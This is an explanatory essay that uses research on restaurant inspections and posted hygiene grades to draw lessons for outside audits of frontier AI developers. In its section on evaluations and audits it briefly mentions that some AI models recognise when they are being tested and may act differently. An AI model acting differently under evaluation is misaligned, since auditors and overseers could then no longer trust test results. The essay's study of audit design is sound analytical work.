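# What the evidence on restaurant inspections and hygiene grades implies for audits of frontier AI

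## How restaurants are inspected and graded, and what an AI audit is

Local health departments routinely send officers into restaurant kitchens to check them against a written health code, and the officers can fine the owner or close the restaurant. Some departments also turn the result into a letter or symbol that the restaurant must display at its door. *Fudging the Nudge* (Ho, 2012), a legal scholar's study of more than 700,000 inspections, recounts that the US Public Health Service proposed letter grades in 1940 and that, by one estimate, about 400 American cities had them in 1951. The federal model food code dropped grades in 1976, and most cities gave them up. Los Angeles introduced grades in 1998 and New York in 2010, and restaurant grading became disclosure researchers' favourite example of a simple public label that works.

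That reputation makes the evidence worth studying closely now that governments and researchers are working out how outsiders should check the companies that train the most capable AI models. Restaurant inspectors and AI auditors both have to look inside a business on behalf of people who cannot, and give them information they can use.

### One inspection, from the door to the window card

New York City inspectors visit about 27,000 establishments at least once a year, and they may enter whenever a place is receiving or preparing food or is open to the public, according to the city Health Department's *What to Expect When You're Inspected* (2016). They give no warning, but a bill before the city council, *NYC Council Introduction 183* (2026), would require two notices, one of them three to six weeks ahead.

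The inspector enters each violation in a handheld computer, and the points depend on the kind of violation and its extent. The New York City Health Department's *How We Score and Grade* gives the minimums. A general violation, such as poorly sanitised utensils, carries at least 2 points. A critical violation, such as serving unwashed salad, carries at least 5. A "public health hazard", meaning a critical violation that can directly make people ill, carries at least 7. The points rise with extent, so one tray of chicken wings held at 115°F instead of the required 140°F carries 7 points, while four or more hot dishes held too cool carry 10. A hazard that the kitchen fails to correct before the inspector leaves usually carries 28.

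The points add up to the inspection score, so lower is better. A total of 0 to 13 is an A, 14 to 27 is a B, and 28 or more is a C. A single uncorrected hazard is enough for a C. The tray of wings and the unwashed salad come to 12 points, which is an A, but one more general violation at 2 points would raise the total to 14 and the grade would be a B.

Under the New York City Health Department's *Food Service Establishment Inspection Procedures*, however, a restaurant that does badly on the first visit of a cycle, scoring 14 or more, gets no grade. It keeps its previous card in the window, and an inspector returns, again unannounced, at least seven days later and typically within a month. Only this reinspection can result in a B or a C. *Threshold Effects in Restaurant Inspections* (Healy, 2026), which uses city data on about 27,500 restaurants, describes one that scored 38 in August 2023,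 well within the C range, then scored 12 three weeks later and received an A. The 38 is in the city's online records but never appeared in the restaurant's window.

A restaurant that gets a B or C receives two cards, one with the letter and one that reads "Grade Pending", and may post either until it has had a chance to contest the violations before the city's administrative tribunal. If the tribunal changes the score enough, the grade changes too. In 2016, fines ranged from $200 to $2,000 per violation, with more for repeat offences. According to New York City's advice to small businesses, the city waives the penalties from any inspection that earns an A, so an A is worth money to an owner even if no customer looks at the card.

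The score also determines when the next visit is due. A restaurant whose worse score in the cycle was between 14 and 27 can expect a new cycle five to seven months later, and one that scored 28 or more can expect it in three to five months.

Closure is separate from grading. The department can close a restaurant that cannot fix a hazard during the inspection, or one that scores 28 or more three times in a row, and the restaurant can reopen only after passing another inspection. In 2018 the city made 48,694 inspections of 26,902 restaurants and closed 1,495 of them, according to records that the NYC Food Policy Center obtained for *Understanding NYC's Restaurant Grading System*. At the end of that year 22,136 restaurants, about 82 percent, held an A.

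### Other places draw the lines elsewhere

In San Diego County, an inspector starts at 100 and subtracts four points for each major risk factor, two for each minor one and one for each lapse in good practice, according to the county's *SD Food Info*. A score of 90 is still an A, so a restaurant can get an A with two major violations and one minor violation.

King County, which contains Seattle, uses four categories with emoji faces instead of letters. Its original 2017 design averaged the points for critical violations over a restaurant's last four routine inspections. It also set separate cut-offs for each zip code to offset differences between inspectors, according to *Food safety rating on a curve* on the health department's blog, Public Health Insider. The county now uses the four-visit average only for restaurants that cook from scratch, uses up to two visits for simpler businesses,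 and sets the cut-offs by type of business, according to its *Food safety rating system*.

| | New York City | San Diego County | King County (restaurants that cook from scratch) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | Violation points added up from 0 | Violation points taken from 100 | Average violation points |
| Visits behind the grade | One | One | Last four routine visits |
| Best category | A: 0–13 | A: 90–100 | Excellent: 0–3.75 |
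| Middle | B: 14–27 | B: 80–89 | Good: 3.76–16.25; Okay: above 16.25 |
| Worst category | C: 28 or more | C: 79 or less | Needs to improve: closed in the last 90 days, or needed multiple return inspections |

The meaning of an A therefore varies from place to place, and sometimes within one place. Ho found that Louisville lowered its minimum score for an A from 93 to 90 and then to 85 during 2011. After the second change, a score of 85 earned an A and 84 earned a C.

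### What a posted grade is supposed to do

Grading is meant to reduce illness through a series of steps. The inspection score measures hygiene, and diners see the grade and understand what it means. Enough diners then change where they eat to affect owners' business, so owners clean up and fewer people fall ill. Any one of these steps can fail even if the others work.

An inspection covers roughly one hour of what may be an 18-hour working day, so the score can reflect a kitchen at its worst or its best. Scores can also improve without any change in the kitchen if inspectors become reluctant to cite a violation that would now lose the owner an A. Handan-Nader, Ho and Elias (2020) warn in *Feasible Policy Evaluation by Design* that studies relying on scores alone cannot separate this citation effect from real changes in hygiene.

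The diner then has to interpret the card correctly. Ho cites a survey that asked 72 food safety professionals what a C meant. Forty percent took it to mean an average restaurant, 32 percent took it to mean one with problems, and the rest were unsure. Sixty-five percent of the professionals said they would eat at a restaurant with a C, compared with 22 percent of the college students in the same survey. Even a diner who interprets the card correctly can't use it to choose between restaurants that all have an A.

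Instead of running a cleaner kitchen, owners can contest violations or fix only the ones that carry points. State health officials have complained for decades that grading leads to such selective fixes. In New York, the waived fines also give owners a reason to clean up that has nothing to do with customers, so cleaner kitchens after 2010 would not by themselves show that anyone was choosing restaurants by grade.

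Illness is the hardest step to observe. Some outbreaks begin with a supplier, and cleaning the restaurant would not prevent them. Health departments can rarely tell which restaurant made someone ill. King County received 3,280 complaints from 2011 to 2016, and laboratory tests confirmed a link to a local restaurant in 21 of them. Researchers therefore have to compare illness rates across whole districts, where a few large outbreaks can hide any effect of grades.

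### Grading is not the same as inspection

Nearly all of these studies compare inspection with a posted grade to inspection without one, which is the point readers most often miss. Los Angeles was already scoring restaurants before it required them to post letter grades. New York had used a point system since 2003, seven years before its first grade card. In the King County trial, inspectors kept visiting restaurants in regions that did not yet have grades. Inspection without a posted result is common. When Ho surveyed twenty large American metropolitan areas, only seven required restaurants to post any summary of their inspection results, and nine used no formal score.

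So studies of grades measure what a card in the window adds to inspections, not how much inspections achieve on their own. Even if grades added nothing, inspections could still be useful, and a city could hardly stop inspecting kitchens for a few years to find out. For AI, whether outside audits make developers more careful is likewise a separate question from whether publishing a rating does, and the grading studies are mainly evidence about publishing a rating.

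### Three statistical ideas

Difference-in-differences compares the change in a place that adopted a policy with the change over the same period in places that did not. Suppose food poisoning falls from 100 cases to 80 in a city that starts posting grades, and from 100 to 90 in the cities around it. The estimated effect is the extra fall of 10 cases. The estimate is right only if, without grades, cases in the city would have fallen as much as in its neighbours. That is often doubtful, because governments tend to adopt grading after a scandal. Pasco County in Florida introduced grades after a severe outbreak, and illness there would probably have dropped from its peak anyway. Governments also tend to introduce grades alongside other reforms, which is one reason researchers still dispute what grades achieved in Los Angeles.

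Randomly choosing who gets the policy first removes much of this doubt, and King County did this with its regions. Where places adopt a policy at different dates without randomisation, Kennedy-Shaffer (2026) recommends planning the study as if it were a trial that randomised those dates.

A placebo test runs the same analysis where the policy could have had no effect. If it finds an "effect" there too, something other than the policy is causing it. Healy's data allow a rough version of this test. On first inspections of open restaurants in New York, 4,812 scored 13, which earns an A, and only 214 scored 14, which does not, a drop of about 96 percent. Inspections of restaurants that have not yet opened carry no grade, and there 36 scored 13 and 18 scored 14, a drop of 50 percent. Some drop therefore appears even without a grade, perhaps because fixed point values make some totals more common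 than others. The drop is much steeper when a grade is at stake, but the ungraded comparison rests on only 54 inspections.

Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Handan-Nader and colleagues calculated that their trial had 85 percent power to detect a 20 percent fall in foodborne illness from grading. If they had used the county's existing administrative regions with the same statistical test, power would have been 33 percent, and the county would have learned very little from a result of "no effect". Power is also lower for smaller effects, so a trial designed to detect a 20 percent fall can easily miss a 5 percent fall.

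### Developers, evaluations and audits

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They publish safety frameworks, which set out the severe risks they test for and what they will do if a model poses one.

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. Testers might give it a series of hacking tasks and count how many it completes, or put it in a situation where a lie would help it finish a job and record how often it lies. An audit is broader. An outside body checks the developer's systems, practices or claims against a standard, using information that the public does not have. Auditors may run their own evaluations, read internal test records, interview staff or examine how well the company protects the model from theft. An evaluation is like taking the temperature of the chicken during a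 restaurant inspection, while an audit is like the whole inspection. Cooks can also take the temperature without an inspector, and developers likewise run many evaluations of their own models.

Pre-deployment means before the developer releases a model to customers or, under some rules, before it makes significant use of the model internally. Restaurants have a similar check, though researchers have mostly studied other inspections. New York inspects new establishments before approving a permit, but this inspection doesn't produce a letter grade. The city withholds the permit from any establishment with a "pre-permit serious" defect, such as improper sewage disposal or no place to wash hands near the food.

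The evidence on grades comes from restaurants that are already open and are inspected repeatedly. Later visits correct a lenient or unlucky score within months, and a health department can average the scores from several visits. A single audit before a model's release allows neither. This matters less if the developer runs the model on its own servers, because it can still alter or withdraw the model, and auditors could return every few months, as inspectors do. If the developer lets anyone download the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), nobody can later withdraw it from use.

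AI auditors have an easier job than restaurant inspectors in one respect. A kitchen changes by the hour, but a model's weights stay the same until the developer changes them, so testers can examine exactly what customers will get. However, some models show evaluation awareness, meaning that they recognise when they are being tested, and may act differently as a result. Restaurant staff also act differently when an inspector arrives, but the inspector can still find physical evidence of earlier conditions, such as mouse droppings from the night before.

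## Inspection scores and sales after grades were posted

Inspection scores improved in both Los Angeles and New York after restaurants had to post grades, and restaurants with an A took in more money than restaurants with a B. The sales figures are easier to interpret than the scores because they reflect customers' choices. Inspectors produce the scores, which can improve because kitchens became cleaner, because inspectors changed how they cited violations, or because a health department rewrote its scoring rules, as Los Angeles did twice in nine months.

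### Los Angeles

Los Angeles County adopted restaurant grade cards after a local CBS station showed hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens on three consecutive evenings in November 1997. The county's supervisors voted for the cards a month later, and inspectors began issuing them on 16 January 1998. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) matched the county's inspections from 1996 to 1998 with confidential sales-tax records for 13,544 restaurants.

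The average score rose from about 75 out of 100 in 1996 to about 90 by the spring of 1998. Most of that rise came from changes in scoring. Until July 1997, inspectors could take off up to 40 points for their overall impression of a restaurant, and Jin and Leslie estimate that dropping this deduction added about 8 points. They attribute another 2.3 points to a smaller revision in March 1998, and 4.4 points, or about 5 percent, to compulsory grade cards.

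The 4.4 points come from a before-and-after comparison. Every restaurant in the county received a card at its first inspection after 16 January, so there was no comparison group that inspectors kept scoring without cards. Jin and Leslie also had only two months of inspections between the first cards and the March revision to separate the effects of the two changes. The baseline is also doubtful. Average scores fell from 84 in the third quarter of 1997 to just under 82 in the fourth, probably because the television report made inspectors stricter. If so, some of the rise in 1998 may be due to inspectors returning to their usual standards.

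Jin and Leslie knew that inspectors might be raising some restaurants' scores to give them an A, because scores began to cluster at exactly 90, the lowest A. They therefore looked separately at defects in the building, such as broken lavatories, poor ventilation and damaged walls. An inspector can't easily overlook these, since the next inspector will see them too and may ask why nobody recorded them. Points lost for such defects fell by 19 percent. This is the best sign in the Los Angeles scores that owners made real improvements, though it concerns the building more than the handling of food.

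The comparison was better for revenue because inspectors arrived at random times, so during 1998 some restaurants already had a grade card while others were still waiting for their first graded inspection. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue hardly changed with its hygiene score. Once cards were compulsory, revenue was 5.7 percent higher than before at restaurants with an A, 0.7 percent higher at those with a B, and about 1 percent lower at those with a C. The average restaurant took in roughly $260,000 a year, so an A was worth nearly $15,000 a year.

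Customers evidently noticed the cards, but their response doesn't explain why scores rose, because diners would prefer an A to a B whether or not kitchens had become cleaner. Later researchers disputed Jin and Leslie's findings on illness but did not re-examine their results on scores and revenue.

Some cities in the county were slow to make display compulsory. Restaurants there received the same card but did not have to post it. Their scores still rose by about 3.3 points, perhaps because owners expected posting to become compulsory soon. Where display was optional, restaurants with an A did not do significantly better on revenue than restaurants with a B, so an A was apparently worth more when competitors had to show their Bs. Jin and Leslie suggest that news coverage had led people to believe the cards were compulsory everywhere. Diners would then have assumed that a restaurant without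 a card in its window had not been inspected yet, so a restaurant could conceal a B by not posting it.

### New York

The main study of New York's scores comes from the city Health Department, which runs the grading programme. *Impact of a Letter-Grade Program on Restaurant Sanitary Conditions and Diner Behavior* (Wong, McKelvey and colleagues, 2015) covers the unannounced first inspection of each cycle, before owners could prepare for a return visit. In July 2008, 28 percent of restaurants scored well enough for an A. The share was 31 percent when grading began in July 2010 and 46 percent three years later.

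The improvement was slow to appear. Ho found no improvement in New York's scores using 17 months of data from after the launch. In Wong and colleagues' figures, restaurants were slightly less likely to score in the A range in the first year of grading than in the year before. Wong and colleagues attribute the drop to the order of the visits, since the department began with restaurants that had done badly under the old system.

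The breakdown by type of violation is more informative than the total. Between the year before grading and the third year after it, average points per inspection for inadequate hand-washing facilities fell from 1.45 to 0.58. Points for having no certified food-safety supervisor on site fell from 1.37 to 0.79, and points for vermin fell from 3.33 to 2.95. Points for cold food kept too warm rose slightly, from 2.59 to 2.75, and points for hot food kept too cool hardly changed.

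An inspector has little discretion over whether a certified supervisor is present or a hand-washing sink exists, so a citation effect is unlikely to explain all of those declines. But an owner can install a sink or send a manager on a course once, whereas keeping food cold takes attention on every shift. The grades seem to have encouraged one-off fixes more than they improved daily food handling. However, Wong and colleagues also report that temperature violations, when inspectors cited them, became less severe on average.

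It is also unclear how much of this the grades caused. Wong and colleagues could not find a suitable comparison city, because other places write and score their health codes differently. New York had also begun inspecting restaurants that scored poorly more often, exposed them to more fines, offered more training and improved its website. Wong and colleagues say they cannot tell which of these changes mattered most.

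Meltzer, Rothbart and colleagues (2017), in *What are the Financial Implications of Public Quality Disclosure?*, found a similar delay. Scores on first inspections got worse by about 2.4 points when grading started, then improved by about 1.5 points a quarter before levelling off. Final scores, after any reinspection, improved by about 5 points immediately. Owners may have learned to pass reinspections before they learned to keep their kitchens in order between visits.

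Fines are a poor measure of hygiene here. The average fine rose by $65 to $100 per inspection when grading began, and the increase had disappeared by the second quarter afterwards. But the city began waiving fines for restaurants with an A on 18 January 2011, which would have lowered the average even if hygiene had not changed.

### Winners and losers in New York

In 2012 Mayor Michael Bloomberg credited the grades with a 9.3 percent rise in total restaurant sales, worth $800 million. A simple before-and-after comparison gives this some support. *Is Public Grading Worth the Costs?* (Meltzer, Rothbart and colleagues, 2015), an earlier presentation of the same project, reported that average sales rose by $8,000 to $10,000 per restaurant per quarter.

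The gain disappeared once the researchers compared the city's restaurants with restaurants in two neighbouring suburban counties that did not require posted grades, and with grocers, entertainment venues and similar businesses that New York does not grade. Grading had no detectable effect on the average restaurant's sales across the city. In the part of the city bordering those suburbs, restaurants' sales grew more slowly than they would have without grading.

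*What a Difference a Grade Makes* (Rothbart, Schwartz and colleagues, 2019) followed more than 15,000 New York restaurants over 28 months. Compared with a B, an A raised a restaurant's revenue, lowered its fines and made it less likely to close. A C reduced revenue and made closure more likely. Together with the flat average, this suggests that grades moved customers between restaurants without persuading more people to eat out. If so, an A is most valuable to an owner whose competitors have lower grades, and by 2018 most of the city's restaurants had an A.

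A restaurant with an A probably differs from one with a B in other ways, such as better management, that could also bring in customers. Rothbart and colleagues therefore compared each restaurant with itself at other times and adjusted for how well it had complied with the food-safety rules. The 2015 presentation also lists a regression discontinuity design, which compares restaurants that just made the A, with a score of 13, with those that just missed it, with a 14. If chance decides which side of the cutoff a restaurant lands on, the two groups should be almost the same, and any gap in sales must come from the card. However, scores cluster at 13 in Healy's more recent data, which suggests that chance does not decide this.

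To keep individual tax records confidential, the city's finance department released average sales for randomly chosen groups of about ten restaurants. This shouldn't bias the results, but it makes small effects harder to detect.

### What diners notice and what they conclude

In a telephone survey the Health Department commissioned in early 2012, 81 percent of adult New Yorkers had seen a grade card, and 88 percent of those, or about 71 percent of all adults, said they considered grades when choosing where to eat. But only 22 percent of the people the pollsters tried to reach took part, and people may overstate how carefully they choose a restaurant.

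Other evidence is less encouraging. According to *Defining Food Safety Inspection*, a review of the research, most consumers say they do not use inspection results to decide where to dine, although in one study 62 percent said they did. For the 2025 article *15 Years After Their Creation, Do NYC Restaurant Grades Still Matter*, reporters from the New York news site Hell Gate talked to people outside Carbone, a restaurant popular with celebrities that had recently received a B. The reporters found nobody who thought the grade mattered, and they saw no grade card on display.

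A score may have more influence if people see it while they are still choosing where to eat. San Francisco already required restaurants to post a numerical score on the premises when the review site Yelp began to show the scores on its pages. *Digitizing Disclosure* (Dai and Luca, 2018), a study done in collaboration with Yelp and the city, used difference-in-differences to compare restaurants with low scores to those with higher ones. It found that posting the scores on Yelp cut purchase intentions for the low scorers by 12 percent. Dai and Luca then helped design a "hygiene alert" that appeared only on the pages of restaurants with poor scores, and it reduced purchase intentions by a further 9 percent.

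These figures measure purchase intentions rather than sales, so they aren't directly comparable with those from Los Angeles. The alert is still informative because it used the same low-score threshold as the first test and only made the bad result harder to miss. Restaurants with an alert were also less likely to get a second one. They may have cleaned up, but alerts depend on inspectors' findings, so changes in what inspectors cited could also have contributed.

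Even people who notice a score may misread it. In *What do consumers learn from regulator ratings?*, Kim and Martin (2021) asked 1,149 Californians to guess how many San Francisco restaurants in each score range had a high-risk violation, and offered a bonus for accurate answers. Participants also said how much they would pay per person at their usual restaurant if it had a score in each range. The table shows the answers of the group that received no extra information.

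| Inspection score | Restaurants with a high-risk violation | Average guess | Average price people would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96–100 | 0% | 13% | $25.54 |
| 91–95 | 18% | 14% | $23.76 |
| 86–90 | 27% | 18% | $20.50 |
| 81–85 | 76% | 22% | $18.30 |
| 76–80 | 80% | 27% | $15.44 |
| 71–75 | 91% | 33% | $13.22 |

The share of restaurants with a high-risk violation nearly triples just below a score of 86, but the price people would pay drops there by only $2.20. People treated the score as a smooth scale, perhaps like a school exam mark, and did not notice that serious violations become the norm below 86. They also guessed that 35 percent of restaurants scored above 90, when 59 percent did, so a restaurant scoring 88 looked better against its competitors than it was.

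Kim and Martin gave another group the city's descriptions of what the scores mean, along with how common they are. This raised the average guess for scores of 81 to 85 only from 22 to 25 percent, and it also raised the guess for scores of 96 to 100, where the true figure was zero. The descriptions seem to have made people somewhat more worried about restaurants in general, but not much better at telling risky ones from safe ones.

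A letter grade could help here if the health department put the cut-off at the score where the risk jumps, but a cut-off in the wrong place would hide the jump. Anyone who sorted the results of an AI audit into a few public categories would face the same choice, and would first need to know which results are associated with serious failures.

### When restaurants could refuse a grade

Economists have long argued that good firms don't need to be forced to reveal their quality. Suppose that any restaurant can publish its grade at no cost and that diners trust the grade. The cleanest restaurants will publish. Diners then infer that the others are less clean, which gives the next cleanest a reason to publish too. This continues until only the dirtiest restaurants have any reason not to publish. If this worked for AI, a government could offer developers a trustworthy audit, and all but the worst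 would choose to take it and publish the results.

Maricopa County, Arizona, which contains Phoenix, came close to testing this. Since October 2011, its inspectors have arrived unannounced and asked the manager, before starting, whether the restaurant wants a grade. If the manager agrees, the county publishes an A, B, C or D on its website and gives the restaurant a card that it may display. If the manager declines, the website shows "not participating". The website lists the violations in either case, so a determined diner could work out the missing grade.

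Bederson, Jin and colleagues (2016) found in *Incomplete Disclosure* that managers agreed to be graded at only 58 percent of inspections. They agreed at 66 percent of inspections with A-level results, 49 percent with B-level results, and 30 percent with C- or D-level results. Cleaner restaurants were more willing overall, as the theory predicts. But about half of the restaurants that declined would have received an A, so a diner who assumed the worst about them would often have been wrong.

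Some restaurants may not have agreed to a grade because the person with authority to agree was out when the inspector arrived, or because a cautious manager did not want to commit before knowing the result. Neither reason explains why A restaurants with no violations were less likely to agree than those with one to three minor violations. At their most recent inspection, 60 percent of the first group had agreed to a grade, compared with 67 percent of the second. Among B restaurants, the cleaner ones were more likely to agree.

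Bederson and colleagues think the best restaurants were countersignalling, which means showing confidence by not bothering to prove oneself. An A doesn't distinguish an excellent kitchen from one that only just qualifies, and an excellent restaurant can rely on its reputation instead. The evidence for this is that A restaurants with better Yelp records and past inspections were less likely to agree to a grade, while restaurants with lower grades did not show this pattern.

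Countersignalling would work, though, only if diners noticed that a grade was missing and took it as a good sign, which seems a lot to expect. A research assistant who visited 26 restaurants in one neighbourhood found only seven displaying a card, all of them As. A simpler possibility is that well-known restaurants gain little from a grade, so their managers don't bother to post it. Bederson and colleagues reply that this doesn't make clear why the weaker A restaurants would be keener to post than both the stronger ones and the Bs. On either account, diners could learn little about a restaurant's hygiene from a missing grade.

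There is also little sign that the voluntary grades made kitchens cleaner. Violations per inspection in Maricopa had been falling steadily since 2007, and they kept falling after October 2011 with no obvious change in the trend. The county revised its food code at the same time, which could have hidden a modest effect.

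## Before-and-after studies of illness in Los Angeles and New York

For about fifteen years, the best-known evidence that restaurant grades protect diners was a 20 percent fall in hospital admissions for foodborne illness in Los Angeles. Researchers using data from more years have since found that admissions fell just as much in nearby counties that introduced no grades. After New York City required restaurants to post grades, salmonella infections fell faster there than in the rest of the state, but they fell almost as fast in the city's suburbs.

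### The 20 percent finding

Jin and Leslie used hospital records because a lenient inspector can raise a restaurant's score without reducing hospital admissions. They collected data on admissions for digestive disorders across California from 1995 to 1999, and counted an admission as foodborne if the diagnosed illness comes from food in more than 90 percent of cases.

They compared these admissions in Los Angeles County with two control groups. One was admissions for foodborne illness in the rest of California, to allow for anything that affected the whole state. The other was admissions for digestive disorders not caused by food, such as ulcers and haemorrhoids, to allow for anything that changed the number of patients Los Angeles hospitals admitted.

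| Hospital admissions | 1997 | 1998 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foodborne, Los Angeles | 405 | 351 | −13.3% |
| Foodborne, rest of California | 634 | 654 | +3.2% |
| Other digestive, Los Angeles | 59,585 | 61,305 | +2.9% |
| Other digestive, rest of California | 139,645 | 145,261 | +4.0% |

If foodborne admissions in Los Angeles had risen by 3.2 percent, as they did elsewhere in the state, the county would have had about 418 in 1998. It had 351, or 16 percent fewer. Admissions for other digestive disorders rose in both places, so Los Angeles hospitals weren't simply admitting fewer patients. Using a fuller model that accounted for when each city made the cards compulsory, Jin and Leslie estimated that foodborne admissions fell by about 20 percent where restaurants had to display the card and 13 percent where display was optional.

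Illnesses could have fallen without any kitchen improving if diners had moved from dirtier restaurants to cleaner ones. Jin and Leslie used their revenue data to estimate the effect of such moves, and concluded that they could not explain the whole fall. The same calculation suggested that meals at home had become safer by about as much as meals in restaurants. Jin and Leslie attributed this to supermarkets, which also received grade cards. But safer ingredients would have produced the same pattern, and Southern California had recently had a serious problem with its eggs.

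Jin and Leslie repeated the analysis with county health officials in Simon, Leslie and colleagues (2005), *Impact of Restaurant Hygiene Grade Cards on Foodborne-Disease Hospitalizations*. Using data from 1993 to 2000, they found that hospitalizations for foodborne disease fell by 13.1 percent in 1998 and that the decrease lasted through the next two years.

### The outbreak before the grades

Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) were the first to check the Los Angeles finding, which they had relied on while designing the King County trial. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, they explain that they had planned to use hospital admissions as a main measure of success, but calculated that admissions varied so much from year to year that the trial could easily miss a 20 percent effect. They then wanted to know why the effect had been so easy to see in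 Los Angeles.

By that time the finding had influenced policy in many places. In an appendix to the 2018 manuscript of their study, Ho and colleagues list 44 jurisdictions in seven countries that since 2003 had considered publishing restaurant inspection results. In 27 of them (61 percent), officials or commentators cited the fall in illness during the debate, nearly always as a settled fact. The health officer of Hamilton, Ontario, was one of the few who doubted it, and said of the officials in Los Angeles, "They're not going to tell you it's a dud." An undated brief from CityHealth, which promotes health policies to American cities, uses the 13.1 percent figure to argue for grading.

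Ho and colleagues extended the hospital data to cover 1983 to 2009. They also collected reports of salmonella infections going back to 1964. These reports, which California doctors and laboratories must send to health departments, are much more complete than hospital records. From 1995 to 1999, Los Angeles averaged 1,701 laboratory-confirmed salmonella infections a year and only 213 hospital admissions for salmonella.

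The longer data include one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history, which peaked in Los Angeles in 1994, a year before Jin and Leslie's data begin. Health officials in five southern counties reported that illnesses from the strain found in eggs had risen 700 to 1,782 percent over six years. Investigators traced much of the outbreak to a single large egg ranch. Egg producers responded by testing for salmonella, vaccinating hens and adopting stricter safety rules, and infections declined. Northern California had no overall increase during the outbreak, so it had no similar decline afterwards.

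About 61 percent of the foodborne admissions in Jin and Leslie's data were for salmonella, so their study compared a county recovering from an outbreak with a control group that included places that had never had it.

Orange County, just south of Los Angeles, is a better comparison because the outbreak affected it about as badly and it has not graded restaurants in modern times.

| Reported salmonella infections per 100,000 people | Los Angeles | Orange County |
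|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (Los Angeles introduces grades) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

In 1998 the rate fell by 3.9 infections per 100,000 people in Los Angeles, or about 20 percent, and by 8.3 in Orange County, or about 41 percent. A difference-in-differences calculation on these two counties would imply that grades caused an extra 4.4 infections per 100,000 people. That is implausible, and most of the gap disappears by 1999, when the rate had fallen over two years by 41 percent in Los Angeles and 46 percent in Orange County. A single neighbouring county is a noisy comparison, but the figures show that a fall as large as the one in Los Angeles could happen without grades, at the same time and in the same part of the state.

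Ho and colleagues then ran a placebo test by applying Jin and Leslie's original model to the nine other counties of Southern California, as if those counties had adopted grade cards when Los Angeles did. None of them changed its grading policy in those years, although San Diego and Riverside had graded restaurants for decades. The model estimated that the imaginary compulsory cards cut foodborne admissions by 24 percent and the imaginary optional cards by 27 percent. For the real cards in Los Angeles, the same model and data gave reductions of 27 percent for compulsory cards and 24 percent for optional ones.

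### An error in the statistical model

Besides the problem with the outbreak, Jin and Leslie's model left out a term, which made its estimate of the cards' effect too large.

The model used separate trends for foodborne and other digestive admissions in Los Angeles, but a single trend for both in the rest of California. Almost everywhere, though, foodborne admissions were falling while other digestive admissions were rising.

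Ho and colleagues illustrate the consequence with an example. Suppose that grades have no effect, and that in both Los Angeles and the rest of California foodborne admissions fall by 10 percent while other digestive admissions rise by 10 percent. A correct comparison would show no difference between the places. The faulty model averages the two trends in the rest of California, which gives an expected change of zero. Against that baseline, foodborne admissions in Los Angeles look 10 percent lower than expected and other digestive admissions look 10 percent higher. Subtracting one from the other gives a false estimate that grades cut foodborne illness by 20 percent.

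The missing interaction term would let the two kinds of illness follow separate trends in the control group too. The table below gives the change in foodborne admissions estimated from 1995–1999 data, converted to percentages from Ho and colleagues' results. Their figures for the original model are slightly higher than Jin and Leslie's because they had a slightly different version of the hospital records.

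| Model and comparison | Display compulsory | Display optional |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, Los Angeles against the rest of California | −27% | −24% |
| Missing term added, same comparison | −18% | −14% |
| Missing term added, campylobacter included | −10% | −10% |
| Missing term added, Los Angeles against the rest of Southern California | 0% | +6% |

With the term added and the rest of California as the comparison, the 18 percent fall is still statistically significant. The result disappears only when the comparison also accounts for the outbreak, either by using Southern California as the control group or by giving salmonella less weight.

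Campylobacter, a bacterium often caught from poultry, is the other leading cause of bacterial food poisoning in America. Jin and Leslie had left it out, apparently because only about 80 percent of cases come from food. They had included cysticercosis, a tapeworm infection, which accounted for 1,233 of the roughly 5,000 foodborne admissions in their data. Most American patients with cysticercosis caught it abroad, and symptoms can take years to appear, so restaurant grade cards posted in 1998 could hardly have prevented many of those admissions that year.

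The 13.1 percent estimate also has problems. Ho and colleagues ran a plain difference-in-differences on the same years and found a fall of about 4 percent, which could easily be due to chance. They got close to 13 percent only after dropping quarters in which an area had fewer than three admissions. Simon and colleagues reported 7,972 observations of a possible 10,944. Ho and colleagues suspect that the missing observations were months when an area had no admissions, and leaving them out would bias the result.

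The cards may still have reduced illness by 5 or 10 percent, because the margin of error around the zero in the last row of the table runs from a fall of about 18 percent to a rise of about 22 percent. Ho and colleagues' simulations suggest that a study of this kind, even with the right model, would have had less than a 50 percent chance of detecting a real fall of 20 percent. The original model, by contrast, was prone to false positives and would have shown a significant effect in about 22 percent of cases where there was none, compared with the usual 5 percent.

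*The False Promise of Simple Information Disclosure* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2017), an early version of the re-analysis, called the original finding "erroneous". The published article concludes more cautiously that the finding does not hold up. This caution seems right, because the re-analysis removes the evidence for a large benefit but does not rule out a modest one.

These studies have low statistical power because outbreaks of foodborne illness vary so much in size. According to national data that Ho and colleagues cite, the largest 10 percent of outbreaks cause 87 percent of outbreak hospitalisations, so one contaminated product can affect a year's illness figures more than everything restaurants do. Judging AI audits by counting serious incidents would probably be difficult for the same reason, because a few large incidents could dominate the count.

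### Whether the cards helped the whole region

Jin and Leslie (2019), in their reply to *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, maintained that hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell in Los Angeles relative to the rest of California. They found a pronounced fall compared with central and northern California, but no significant fall compared with the rest of southern California. They suggested that the Los Angeles cards might also have reduced illness in neighbouring counties. If so, Orange County would be a poor control group, and the placebo test would have detected a real effect of the cards.

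In *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, a response to the reply, Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) quote Jin and Leslie as accepting that results with the missing term are "more trustworthy". The two sides' remaining disagreement was about why all of Southern California improved.

Spillovers could occur because people from Orange County eat in Los Angeles and a restaurant chain might tighten its rules in every branch, but several facts count against them as the main explanation.

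The first problem is timing. Salmonella had been declining in Los Angeles since 1994, more than three years before the first card. According to Jin and Leslie's own figures, restaurants had not yet received a card on about 85 percent of restaurant-days in the first quarter of 1998. Handan-Nader and Ho point out that the original model still yields a full-sized effect for that quarter, both in Los Angeles and across the rest of southern California. Some owners may have cleaned up before their inspection, but it is hard to see why owners in San Diego, 120 miles away, would have done so just as quickly.

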